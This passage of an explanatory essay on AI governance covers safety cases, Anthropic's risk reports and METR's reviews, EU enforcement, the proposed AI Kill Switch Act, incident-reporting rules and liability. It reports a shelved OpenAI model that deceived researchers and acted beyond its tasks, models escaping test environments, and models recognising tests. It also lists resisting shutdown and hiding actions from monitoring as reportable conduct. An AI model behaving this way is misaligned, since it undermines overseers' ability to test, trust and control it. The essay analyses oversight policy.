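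Setting out the parts lets a critic challenge each one. The claim holds with the fault tree's original figures. But if the manager is as careless as Anthropic's testers were, the hotel would lose its bookings about once in 770 years, which is too often for the claim to hold.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer can make about advanced AI, including that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, and that it behaves well even when it could do harm. The first is the easiest to support, but it applies only until the model improves.

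AI developers have begun to publish documents of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Karnofsky, who had proposed advisory AI 13 years earlier, was one of its authors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from eight claims that the risk from misalignment is low. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Four narrower arguments support this claim, and the report rates their conclusions only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.16%. But one argument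 relies on experience with earlier models and another on alignment tests of the current ones, and both are weaker if models recognise tests. If those two always failed together, the chance would rise to 0.8%. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### METR's review

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the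 public evidence suggested.

These judgements are compatible. A hotel owner who limits an agent to £200 of refunds a day can be sure it won't bankrupt the hotel, even without knowing whether it will refund the right guests. The models in the report include Mythos 5, which attacked real organisations in AISI's tests, so "low risk" refers to catastrophes, not harm in general.

The reassurance comes mostly from the models' limits, so Anthropic will need a new argument for each more capable model. It may have little time to find one if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

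Outside reviews can improve a developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. But readers may not be able to check a reviewer's reasons. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, much as it previously had to rely on Anthropic's.

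Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have merely taught the model to do well on them.

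There is also no outside authority to decide how much risk is too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the latest version drops its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. A safety case is much less useful if the developer can proceed without showing that the risk is acceptable.

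### The model OpenAI shelved

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

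The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a commercially valuable product. But a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes can also select one that passes by luck. Suppose a test catches a misaligned model 90% of the time. If a developer tests five misaligned versions, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. This doesn't mean that it happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, but the number of failed attempts is important evidence and a safety case should include it.

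Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally. In its risk report, Anthropic considers a catastrophe from customers' use of misaligned models unlikely compared with one from use inside the company. Internal models may have access to the company's own code, computers and training runs, while customers' agents don't. If OpenAI's situation is similar, deciding whether to release a model affects the smaller part of the catastrophic risk, though probably the larger part of the everyday harm.

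### European enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first big test of these powers concerns the summer's escapes from test environments. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, which the Commission's AI Office judged insufficient. The office then sent both companies formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

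Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could follow in December or January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research. All four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing. The Commission might answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strictest AI rules would not apply when developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

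### A kill switch and reporting thresholds

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that would require large developers to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

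The bill covers only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, these thresholds will likely limit the bill to major developers. A small company would be exempt, even though a badly designed harness could make the same model more dangerous.

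A sudden shutdown could also cause harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill directs the Secretary to consider this risk, and mentions slowing the model down or moving its users to an earlier version as alternatives.

Companies would also have to report serious incidents, which the Office of Rep. Lieu presents as a way to learn from failures. Two existing sets of rules have the same purpose. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

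| Rule | Examples of what a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious damage to property | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
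| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage; resisting a shutdown; hiding actions from monitoring | 15 days |

The deletion at PocketOS would fall far below the bill's damage threshold. The bill also covers "loss of control", which includes a model pursuing an unintended goal or disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, but whether a car rental database is such a setting is open to argument. The summer's break-ins might fall outside the bill because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which a network with an accidental internet connection arguably isn't. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could claim that exception instead.

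High reporting thresholds can also hide damage that is spread across many companies. If a faulty update cost 1,000 companies $100,000 each, the total would be $100 million, but each company would see only its own loss. The developer might never learn the total unless its customers reported their losses. Requiring reports of smaller failures and near misses would help reveal such damage and provide some of the missing data on failure rates. It would also produce many trivial reports, and the counts would mean little unless developers stated how many runs they had searched.

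The bill's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic's earliest break-in, in January, went unnoticed for about seven months, and such a deadline wouldn't have revealed it any sooner. The rule could discourage companies from searching their records unless the law also required them to search. The public might not see the reports, because the bill exempts the private information in them from freedom of information requests.

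The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. The same is true of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House of Representatives bill, which would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI.

### Who pays when an agent errs

None of these rules entitles the hotel's guest to a refund. Courts have so far tended to hold the business that uses an AI system responsible to its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred companies that develop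 or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The hotel would therefore probably have to compensate a guest whose stay the agent wrongly cancelled. Its contract with the agent's supplier would largely determine whether it could recover the money, and software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay. Blame can be hard to divide, as in the PocketOS case, where Crane, Railway and the agent all contributed to the deletion.

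The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims against suppliers easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position couldn't use it to claim for a deleted business database.

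Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent frequent small failures, because they pay for each one. It works less well for catastrophes, since a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth £1 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing £10 billion of damage. The expected harm is £10 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay only £1 million of it. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes wouldn't close that gap. Compulsory insurance could, if it covered the full £10 billion, but the insurer would have to set a premium without a reliable estimate of the risk.
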